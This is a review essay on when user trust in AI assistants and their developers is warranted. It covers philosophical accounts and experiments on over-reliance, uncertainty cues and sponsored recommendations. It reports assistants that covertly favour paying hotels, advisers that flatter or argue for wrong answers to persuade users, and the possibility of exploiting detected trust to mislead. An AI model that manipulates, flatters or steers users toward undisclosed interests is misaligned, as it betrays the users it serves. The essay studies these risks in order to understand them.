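# Calibrating Warranted Trust in AI Assistants and Their Developers

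## What justified trust in an assistant and its developer requires

An AI assistant is a computer system that converses in ordinary language and plans and carries out actions for a user. It might book a flight, answer a medical question or pay a bill from the user's account. A user who hands over such a task depends on both the assistant, which may make mistakes or pursue the wrong goal, and its developer, the organisation that builds or supplies it and has interests of its own. Users who trust them too little miss out on help, while those who trust them too much can lose money or privacy or damage their health.

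Researchers at Google have given a detailed account of when users should trust AI assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study, devotes its twelfth chapter to trust. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) develops that chapter into a paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper's six authors all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google makes Gemini, one of the early assistants they name, so they were writing about when the public should trust companies like their employer. Their argument is philosophical and reports no new experiments, so readers can check its steps themselves, but their choice of remedies calls for a little more caution.

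### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust always concerns a particular party and a particular task. For example, a person may trust an accountant with a tax return but not with a car repair. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party, so people may trust a party that doesn't deserve it or fail to trust one that does.

Relying on someone means predicting what they will do from what they have done before, and acting on that prediction without considering their motives. Trusting someone, as Manzini and colleagues use the word, also means expecting something of their motives, values or commitments, and so risking betrayal. But people often cannot form any view of the other side's motives. A patient arriving at a hospital knows nothing about the staff's characters but does know that licences, professional rules and laws govern their work.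 The paper calls the patient's attitude confidence. By this reasoning, when the other party may legitimately have competing aims, people should look for assurances and guarantees that reduce the need for trust. A user's dealings with a large company fit that case rather well.

### Justified, warranted and calibrated trust

Justified, calibrated and warranted trust are easy to confuse. Trust is justified when the user's evidence gives good reason for it. It is calibrated when its level matches how trustworthy the other party is. It is warranted when the other party's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the trustworthiness did.

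The causal definition comes from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, who tie it to a "contract", meaning whatever the user expects the system to do. To measure warranted trust, they propose recording how much people trust a system, making the system worse or better, and recording their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

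Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. In an example adapted from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, a user trusts a system because its interface looks polished. This trust may turn out well, since well-funded companies tend to pay for both good design and good models. If the user expects correct answers nine times in ten and the system gives them that often, the trust is calibrated. Suppose an update then cuts accuracy to six in ten but leaves the interface unchanged. The user still expects nine. The trust was never based on the system's ability, so it was unwarranted even before the update, when it did no harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a similar case between people, in which someone trusts a person who is known to be unreliable but happens to be reliable this once.

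Jacovi, Miller and colleagues note that other writers sometimes use "calibrated" to mean warranted. The example of the polished screen is a good reason to keep the two terms separate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also accepts that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Trust can also be justified without being warranted, as when a user trusts a bad product after reading a convincing but forged test report.

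The Google authors write about "well-calibrated" trust in their chapter and "justified" trust in their FAccT paper. A footnote in the paper distinguishes two senses of "justified", one about the user's evidence and one about whether the other party deserves trust, and adopts the first. It also treats justified trust as permissible, not required, so a user who has good reasons to trust may still decline. Yet when the authors state their conditions, they switch to the second sense and describe an assistant that really is trustworthy. It is clearest to read the conditions as an account of trustworthiness, and to treat a user's grounds for believing that they are met as a separate question.

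### Two objects of trust, two types

Users can trust the assistant or its developer, and they can trust either one's competence or its alignment. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant or developer can do what users expect of it. Alignment trust is the belief that it acts in line with the user's interests and values. Following Manzini and colleagues, each cell below gives what must be true for that trust to be justified.

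| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It has the abilities its job calls for. | Its conduct fits the user's values and interests. |
| Developer | It has the skill to build an assistant with those abilities. | It has the skill, the motives and the commitments to build an assistant that serves the user. |

The assistant's row depends on the developer's, because a capable, aligned assistant requires a developer able and willing to make one. The chapter defined competence trust only for assistants. The FAccT paper extends it to developers, on the grounds that writers on trust in AI often neglect the mistake of overrating a company's skill. The developer's alignment cell also involves competence, since a company may mean well and still not know how to make a system behave as it intends.

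Both texts give the example of a user who thinks of an assistant as a loyal friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes. In fact, its developer designed it to favour flights and hotels from companies that paid for privileged access. The texts use this example to illustrate misplaced trust in a developer's alignment, but it can also be used to fill in the table's other cells.

The user may be entirely right to trust the assistant's competence, since it finds flights, gets the dates right and completes the payment. The developer is competent too, because the software does exactly what its engineers meant it to do. But the user is wrong to trust the assistant's alignment, because payments from hotels, which the user knows nothing about, influence the choice. The problem began with the developer's alignment, since the developer had a reason to favour someone other than the user and acted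 on it.

Each smooth booking shows that the assistant is competent, but it is almost no evidence that the assistant is aligned with the user. To detect the steering, the user would have to see the cheaper or better hotel that the assistant left out, and only the developer knows what the system optimises for. Whether people notice such steering in practice is a question for experiments. The assistant's friendly manner also plays a role similar to that of the polished screen. If the same assistant came from a company that takes no payments, the user's belief in its loyalty would be correct, but a belief based on its warm manner would be just as unwarranted as before.

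Alignment can also fail by accident. The paper's example is a medical assistant whose developer trained it on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their ailments, so its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. Like the holiday assistant, it does not serve its user's interests, but here the problem is that the developer lacked skill. Better testing might fix the medical assistant, but it would not help with the holiday assistant, which already works as designed.

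Distrust can also do harm, because people who refuse a trustworthy assistant may lose access to tutoring, advice or services that come to depend on such systems. Manzini and colleagues expect such refusals to be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technologies served badly.

### Is trust in a machine a category error?

Some philosophers hold that only beings with motives or commitments can be trusted. On their view, to speak of trusting software is a category mistake, so the question of what justifies trust applies to the developer but not to the assistant.

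Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the affective account, a trusted person acts from goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, but software has no such feelings. On the normative account, a trusted person ought to do what is expected and is open to blame for failing, but software cannot take blame. On the rational account, trusting someone is just predicting what they will do from their past behaviour. AI meets this standard, but Ryan argues that this is reliance rather than trust. Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. A wider range of abilities does not by itself give a system feelings or make it answerable, so the argument extends to today's assistants unless someone can show that they have feelings or are answerable for what they do.

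The philosopher Katherine Hawley distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether a commitment is involved. In her example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner may be disappointed, but feeling betrayed would be inappropriate because the shelf made no commitment.

Ryan warns that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to see it as human and shifts responsibility away from those who make and use it. Freiman (2022) writes in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed the "trustworthy AI" story as a marketing narrative invented by industry.

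Manzini and colleagues offer three replies. One is that people can trust an assistant in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed, built or tested it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. This reply defends trust in the developer but concedes the critics' point about the assistant itself. Ryan expressly allows trust in the people and organisations behind AI, and says that users of the auction site eBay trust the company while merely relying on its algorithms.

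Another reply is that many users know they are talking to a machine and still feel that they trust it. The feeling is real, and it is worth studying because it exposes people to harm, but that does not make it fitting. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, attribute it to the way companies build these products. Voice assistants do many different things through one simple interface, imitate human conversation, and state things without any sign of doubt. If those features produce the feeling, it is weak evidence that the assistant deserves trust, because a bad assistant with the same features would produce it too.

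The remaining reply appears only in the FAccT paper, which argues that reliance presupposes regular and predictable behaviour, and that AI systems are too opaque, complex and autonomous to provide it. Since every trust relationship involves uncertainty, the paper concludes, the concept of trust can apply to these systems. But uncertainty is not enough to turn reliance into trust. People rely on the weather, which is uncertain, but do not feel betrayed when it rains. The paper itself grants that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone. The reply does show that an assistant's track record predicts its future behaviour less reliably than a shelf's does, so users need other kinds of evidence.

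Later writers have tried a more direct approach. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* criticises Ryan's position for applying standards for trust between people to machines without showing that they belong there. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an alternative by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who take trustworthiness to be a disposition to meet one's obligations. On their account, a machine doesn't need goodwill, and its obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. This gives the assistant's row a meaning of its own, but the holiday case poses a problem. The designers intended the assistant to steer customers towards paying hotels. Unless the account puts what users were promised above what designers wanted, the assistant counts as trustworthy because it steers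 customers so well.

On balance, the objection holds against anyone who thinks of an assistant as a friend, and none of the three replies defeats it. The four-cell account can still stand, because the FAccT paper's conditions require motives and commitments only of the developer. They require the assistant to be capable and to fit the user's values and interests, which are facts about its conduct. The earlier chapter is more vulnerable, since it describes alignment trust in assistants as a belief in their good intentions. If that phrase is dropped, a critic can read "trust in the assistant" as reliance on its abilities and on the direction of its behaviour, and keep the rest of the table. On that reading, the company commits the betrayal in the holiday case.

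### Evidence at three levels

Users cannot inspect most of what the table covers, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the practices of the organisation behind it, and governance by third parties such as regulators and auditors.

Developers should do research to prevent accidental misalignment, test their assistants throughout development and study how particular features affect users' judgement. A friendly manner can be acceptable. For example, an AI tutor might use one to keep a child working at calculus without giving the child false beliefs about the tutor's abilities. These design measures cannot justify trust on their own, however. Large models sometimes show abilities or behaviour that nobody predicted, and released assistants meet situations that no test covered, including competition with other assistants for the same concert tickets. Assistants also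 collect intimate information, and no software feature can determine what the company will do with it.

Organisational practices are meant to show that the company deserves trust. Gabriel and colleagues list published principles, internal review bodies, testing teams independent of the builders, and monitoring after release. They put particular weight on verifiable claims, which are precise enough for others to test against evidence. "Payments from hotels never affect the order of results" is verifiable, while "We care about your holiday" is too vague to test. They caution in a footnote that testers who fail to find such a claim false have not shown it to be true.

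A company's own account has obvious limits. Tobacco firms misled customers about smoking, and Volkswagen misled them about emissions. Developers may have sound reasons to keep some information secret, and no single firm can deal with effects on society as a whole, such as those on employment. Commercial aims also conflict with promises. Signing up to a set of principles improves a company's reputation at once, while breaking them often does it little harm.

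Third parties can check whether the internal controls work, hold the company to account and give users a way to seek redress. Without them, only the developer can verify whether its assistant is trustworthy. Yet outside governance depends on the other two levels, because an auditor needs records to examine and a design that permits testing. Responsibility may also be split when one company trains the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant. The model's developer cannot foresee every use, the assistant's supplier may have no access to the model, and each can blame the other after an accident.

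For the holiday assistant, a label on sponsored hotels would help at the design level, but the company that takes the payments also writes the label. If the company published a promise about how it ranks hotels, an outside auditor with access to the ranking system could test it. The user would then depend on the auditor. As Jacovi, Miller and colleagues note about expert opinion, whether an expert is trustworthy is a question of trust between people, which no fact about the AI can answer.

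This programme is odd as a theory of trust because its three levels mainly produce confidence, the patient's attitude to the hospital. By the paper's own account, users need to trust less as they get more evidence, and good documentation can largely replace direct trust in developers. Ryan discusses an employer who treats women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions; they can rely on him without trusting him. Similarly, a developer under strict supervision might fail the paper's condition on motives, yet its users could still be safe while the supervision lasted. The paper does not claim that evidence can remove the need for trust entirely, and it treats documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

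### What the account leaves open

Manzini and colleagues called the risks they described speculative because highly capable assistants that could act for users across many domains did not yet exist. Such assistants now exist and carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, so researchers can study misplaced trust in products people use.

The paper leaves open how much evaluation is enough to justify trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that a test supports trust to the extent that only a system able to keep the contract could pass it and the test cases resemble those the user will bring. Neither condition sets a threshold. A failure rate that is tolerable in restaurant bookings would be alarming in advice about medicines, and the paper does not say who should decide what rate is acceptable.

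It also leaves open whose interests and values an assistant should follow. The conditions in the table refer to the user's, but users sometimes want things that would harm themselves or others. Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles reached through fair deliberation. An assistant built that way will sometimes refuse its user, which would make it less trustworthy to that user by the table's wording. Whether it should count as less trustworthy depends partly on who defines the term. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from FAccT and a sister conference on AI ethics and found that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. Developers have much of that power and employ some of the people who write the definitions.

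## How users judge whether an assistant is competent

The Google paper's table lists four kinds of trust. Trust in an assistant's competence is the easiest of them to study by experiment, because researchers can set the assistant's accuracy and watch what people do.

Outside the laboratory, users often judge an assistant by how its answers look. UC Irvine (2025) described a study in which people had more confidence in a large language model, the text-generating system behind most assistants, when it gave longer explanations, even if the extra length did not make its answers more accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which users tended to trust answers that were fluent and well structured, and answers that came with references, even fabricated ones. Trust typically fell when people looked up the references and found them wrong,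 but users rarely check systematically. Length, references and fluency affect trust in much the same way as the polished screen in the earlier example.

### Measuring reliance

Most experiments measure reliance by recording what people do with advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) uses a typical design in which a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Initial disagreements are the informative cases, and the switch rate is the share of them in which the participant adopts the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject.

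Researchers can then vary the adviser's accuracy and see whether this changes how much people follow its advice, much as in the test for warranted trust that Jacovi, Miller and colleagues proposed.

How often people follow advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they judge it. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions and receive advice that is right on 80 of them. Without advice, each would get 60% right, both on the questions where the advice is right and on those where it is wrong. Each follows the advice 78 times and answers the other 22 questions alone. One follows it indiscriminately, so the advice they follow is right 80% of the time. The other has some sense of when the advice is wrong, so the advice they follow is right more often.

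| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct answers when working alone | Expected total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 62.4 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 75.6 |
| Selective | 72 | 6 | 13.2 | 85.2 |

Both people follow 78% of the advice, which is close to the adviser's accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at that rate might call both well calibrated. Yet the indiscriminate follower does worse than someone who accepts all the advice and gets 80 right. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance distinguish the two people. The indiscriminate one follows 78% of the wrong advice, while the selective one follows 30%.

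Researchers can calculate those shares only if an experiment includes wrong advice. *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, a survey experiment with older Chinese adults, scored "trust calibration" as reliance minus the intention to verify. A set of safety features improved the score, but none of the AI's answers in the survey was wrong. The researchers therefore describe their index as exploratory. The improved score shows that people leaned more towards checking, which would waste time if every answer were correct.

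### When the adviser is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied accuracy as far as possible. Their four experiments used 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, which were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

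The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to defend, right or wrong. Over the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers counted participants as persuaded if their final answer was the adviser's. The table gives the share persuaded in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had defended the right answer in the first four.

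| Experiment | Participants | Told the right answers? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 203 of 420 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | (same group, split at random) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
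| 4, human adviser | 123 US adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, participants felt unsure about the last question, so they were easy to persuade. About 40% would have switched by chance in Experiment 1, but 61% accepted the answer of an assistant they knew had been wrong four times out of four. In Experiment 2, participants weren't told the right answers, and good assistants were no more persuasive than bad ones.

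Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with random assignment and a much harder test. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Students who had been told the right answers along the way followed the previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Students without that feedback followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. This last difference is not statistically significant, so it shows only that they failed to tell the assistants apart, not that people prefer bad advisers.

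The students' reliance reflected the assistant's record, as warranted trust should, but the assistant was wrong on this question and 67% of them gave up a correct answer. A good record makes an assistant's next answer more believable, but doesn't make it right. The record is also useful only if the next question resembles the earlier ones and the assistant is still trying to answer correctly, and here the researchers had changed its instructions.

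Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer, instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations. When students received feedback, hints were also more persuasive if the assistant had a good record (25% against 6%). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply learn whether a source tends to be right, as they would with any signal, while conversation itself makes the source more persuasive.

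In early conversations without feedback, the assistant was much more persuasive when defending true answers than false ones (81% against 48% in Experiment 3). Participants resisted individual false answers but did not become warier of the assistant that kept giving them. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Confidence is a poor safeguard anyway, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion slightly better, but those who rated themselves as more expert did not.

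Trust also started high. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, participants sided with the AI adviser in 83% of disagreements. Feedback mainly reduced trust in advisers that made mistakes.

#### Human advisers and flattery

Experiment 4 recruited adults online and gave some an AI adviser and others a fellow participant as an adviser. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good track record helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers had no special knowledge, had to argue against their own initial answer about half the time, and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's, so the result does not mean that people would prefer an assistant to their doctor. The label "AI" did not cause the result, because the instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", although 94% of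 those who talked to the AI guessed what it was.

To see what made advisers persuasive, the researchers used an AI model to classify the tactics in 3,563 conversations and compared its labels with those of human readers. Flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to persuasion. When the AI flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds of persuasion were about 1.8 times as high, allowing for other tactics. When it flattered them in its opening message, the odds were 2.5 times as high. These are correlations, because flattery was not randomly assigned. Flattery was also clearly not the only thing that made the AI persuasive. GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, was still highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, the model in the earlier experiments.

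#### How far the results reach

Participants in Experiments 1 to 3 were students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 had older participants but always gave feedback, so the finding that people cannot calibrate without feedback comes only from students. They earned nothing for correct answers and had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas real users may have hundreds over months. The questions also favored the adviser, because intuition often gave the wrong answer and participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. A cook asking about a familiar dish would be better able to check it.

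The advisers were unusual too. On a two-option question, an assistant that is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin flip, and one that is always wrong is very informative, because the user can pick the other answer. Commercial assistants are right much more often and usually err by accident. Users could find these mistakes easier to resist, since no one has told the assistant to defend them, but the mistakes are also rarer, so users have fewer to learn from.

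Feedback also taught participants only that the always-wrong assistant's advice was bad, not that the assistant was working against them. In the exit survey of Experiment 1, participants who had used this assistant rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for its advice.

### Disclosing an assistant's limits

If users seldom learn the right answers, developers might tell them in advance where an assistant fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI) with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the estimate. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and those who estimated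 accuracy best earned a bonus.

The researchers had first divided participants into five groups. One group saw no example predictions, another saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw both kinds, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

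Only the warning had a reliable effect, and it affected ratings of individual cases but not answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. After the researchers adjusted for participants' background, the calibration of these ratings differed from that of the group without examples on three of the six performance measures used as benchmarks. Surprisingly, people who received the warning trusted the predictions more, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for those without examples. Admitting weaknesses may make a system seem more trustworthy, which is helpful if users trusted it too little but harmful if they already trusted it too much.

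Which 15 cases participants happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case ratings matched the AI's performance, while what they were told in the onboarding added about 3%. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, and their calibration did not improve as they went along, which fits what Jones and colleagues found without feedback. The study measured stated trust, not whether people would act on a prediction. Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also so closely correlated that they may not have been distinguishing between them.

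### Showing uncertainty

Users can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt. It may help if an assistant instead signals how uncertain it is about each answer. In the research UC Irvine described, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*) found that first-person expressions of doubt lowered participants' confidence in the system and their agreement with it.

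Lower agreement is an improvement only if the answers people reject are the incorrect ones. In the 100-question example, suppose a warning makes the indiscriminate follower accept 60 pieces of advice instead of 78. Over-reliance falls from 78% to 60%, but the number of correct answers also falls, from 75.6 to 72.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions among real users and found much the same trade-off. The interventions generally reduced over-reliance, but they also reduced useful reliance. A disclaimer about relying on the AI improved people's choices, but only on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Highlighting uncertain parts of an answer had the least effect on reliance and made people like the system less. Withholding the explicit answer made people rely more on themselves, but they needed significantly more time.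 Participants' confidence was no guide to how well they were doing, since it rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that the level of detail in uncertainty cues significantly changed how people used and verified a language model's answers. It also describes a shift towards relying on the model and its uncertainty cues. If users rely on the cues instead of checking the answers, they still need to know whether the cues are accurate.

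### Adapting to the user's trust

The same warning may help one user and discourage another who was already too sceptical. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried adapting the assistant's behaviour to each person's trust in it. Participants worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Graduates (30 per condition) answered school science questions, and doctors (20 per condition) diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

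Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant then gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. At those moments, the explanations cut combined over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 20%. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also helped, but falsely telling sceptical users that the AI was "thinking" did not. In a further test with a real language model, accuracy at moments of low or high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

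The timing of explanations mattered, since showing supporting ones all the time made doctors' decisions less accurate. Adapting to users' trust also burdened them, because they had to wait 15 seconds when an explanation appeared and report their trust after every problem. The researchers tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, but none of their methods could reliably detect when it was high or low. Participants also received immediate feedback, which most users do not get, so the experiments do not show that adaptation can replace it. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant able to detect when someone is inclined to believe it could also use that information to mislead them.

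### When there is no right answer to match

All these experiments assume that advice is either right or wrong. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many real decisions don't fit this assumption. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the tool about distance, but distance was not the main problem. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might each have been better than taking either path.

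In what decision theory calls a "small world", the options, possible outcomes and goal are settled, even if some probabilities are unknown. In a "large world", people may not know all their options or what they want. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration belongs to small worlds because it requires a correct answer to judge the advice against, a standard that doesn't change, and a fixed set of goals and alternatives. An assistant can undermine the last two conditions by changing what its user wants during the conversation. Researchers nevertheless apply the idea widely. Ojewale and colleagues (2026), for example, studied trust calibration with language models that support personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions.

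Decision theorists would reply that the problem was badly described. Benk and Sokol recount that Guo, Hullman and colleagues (2024) define good reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs rationally. Hullman and colleagues (2025) add that many experiments don't fully specify the decision, and that without a stated measure of value, researchers can describe what participants did but cannot rigorously call it a mistake. On this view, the hiker's problem should have included the value of shelter and the risk of injury.

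In the 100-question example, someone who followed all the right advice and answered the other 20 questions alone would expect 92 correct answers. The indiscriminate follower falls 16.4 short of this benchmark for two reasons. Following the advice too seldom loses 4.4 answers, because a person who cannot tell good advice from bad would do best to accept all of it and get 80 right. Being unable to tell the difference loses the other 12. Encouraging the person to rely more on the advice could recover only the 4.4. If wrong advice could cause serious harm, the calculation would have to weigh errors differently, and accepting everything might no longer be best.

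The decision theorists are right about tasks with an agreed goal and an answer that someone can eventually check, such as whether a lesion is malignant, a tax form is correct or a program works. These tasks include uncertain diagnoses and, once safety counts as part of the goal, much of the hiker's case. Benk and Sokol are right about choices such as whether to change career or end a relationship, where people work out what they value as they decide and may never learn how the alternative would have gone. A single benchmark for these choices would have to assume preferences that the person is still forming. Both kinds of question often come up in the same conversation. Someone deciding whether to become a nurse can calibrate their trust in an assistant's figures for pay and length of training, because those can be right or wrong, even if no one can score its advice on the decision itself.

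## How users judge whose interests an assistant serves

Someone thinking of becoming a nurse can check an assistant's salary figures. But if the assistant recommends a training college that paid for the mention, everything it says about the college may be true, and the user can't tell from the conversation which other colleges it left out.

Asking again helps only partly, because answers vary anyway. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, found that repeating a request could bring up different products. If a good product is missing, a user would need many answers to tell whether a rival paid or the product was left out by chance. ChatGPT also stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the responses that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. This phrasing resembles a friend's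 advice but doesn't show how the system chose the product.

Researchers have trouble too, because they often test a model through its API, the channel developers provide for other software, and the results can differ from what consumers see. The websites ChatGPT showed as sources through the API overlapped by only 12% on average with those it showed consumers, and the figure for Gemini was 15%.

### Accidents and conflicts of interest

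An assistant can fail its user by accident, like the medical assistant trained on a forum, or because its developer's aims conflict with the user's, like the holiday assistant that favoured paying hotels. The user may see much the same poor recommendation or botched job either way. But a company has good reason to fix an accidental fault it discovers, and reason to keep quiet about a bias it profits from.

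A company that deploys a chatbot can have a conflict of interest even if it didn't train the model. A shop or travel site, for example, can take another company's model and add instructions about what to promote. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying organisation sets. They do not measure how often those goals harm users, and a company funded by subscriptions has less reason to push products than one funded by advertising. Their psychological claims are easier to test, such as the claim that people who notice one good quality in a chatbot tend to assume others, which psychologists call the halo effect.

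### Intelligence, human-likeness and shared reasons

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. The panel offered either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check, and each version came with or without a short rationale. Participants then rated the assistant's ability, its integrity (whether it seemed honest and principled) and its benevolence (whether it seemed to have their interests in mind).

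The researchers assigned the four versions at random so they could attribute differences between the groups to the design, but they found almost none. People noticed the extra functions, but neither these nor the rationale reliably changed how intelligent or humanlike the assistant seemed, or how much they trusted it. On seven-point scales, participants rated its ability 5.4 on average, its integrity 4.8 and its benevolence 4.1. They thought it was capable but were close to neutral on whether it had their interests in mind, which seems sensible given that they had looked at a panel only once.

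The ratings were related, however. Each number below is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, between participants who differed by one standard deviation in how intelligent or how humanlike they found the assistant, with the other of those two ratings held constant.

| | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perceived human-likeness | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.34 |

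People who found the assistant more intelligent also tended to think it better intentioned. Those who found it more humanlike thought it better intentioned but no more able or honest. These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. Seeing the assistant as a person may lead people to believe it cares about them, or people who like the assistant may rate it higher on both. Everyone who had the same version saw identical text, so their disagreements about its benevolence came from differences among the readers.

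Users may also take agreement as a sign that an adviser is on their side. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement about what to do from agreement about why. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

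- Go, because being there shows that you care (matching decision and reasons).
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation (matching decision only).
- Stay at home, because friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself (matching reasons only).

Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma. They chose the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. They may have wanted a challenge from someone who shared their values. But the researchers inferred participants' decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed to disagree with them.

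This preference faded when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that matched only reasons towards the one that matched both, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants were also more reluctant to use any adviser that would act for them. They declined all three in 38% of these cases, compared with 12% when the adviser would only give advice on the same tasks. The figure for drafting messages was 27%, but those cases involved different situations.

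All these choices were hypothetical, so they show what people say they would delegate, not how much they rely on an assistant in practice. Something other than the greater autonomy could also have caused the shift between advisers, because participants could decline only in the later part and did not see how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

The researchers had a language model write replies that paired each possible decision with each value. An assistant that has learned what its user cares about could likewise appeal to those values to justify a product that someone has paid to have promoted. This is a reason for caution when an assistant's reasons match the user's own.

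### Trust in the company behind the assistant

Users who can't tell an assistant's aims from talking to it may judge it by what they think of its creator. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, studied this transfer of trust in four randomised experiments. People's trust in the creator carried over to the system more strongly when the creator could steer the system, and less strongly when the user could steer it or when it acted more autonomously.

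This pattern is reasonable up to a point. The more control a company has over an assistant, the more the company's character affects what the assistant does. But the user and the company can both have control. Someone who sets an assistant's tone and gives it standing instructions may feel in charge while the developer still decides which hotels it can find. An autonomous assistant's behaviour also comes largely from its developer's training, even if no one at the company directs it from moment to moment.

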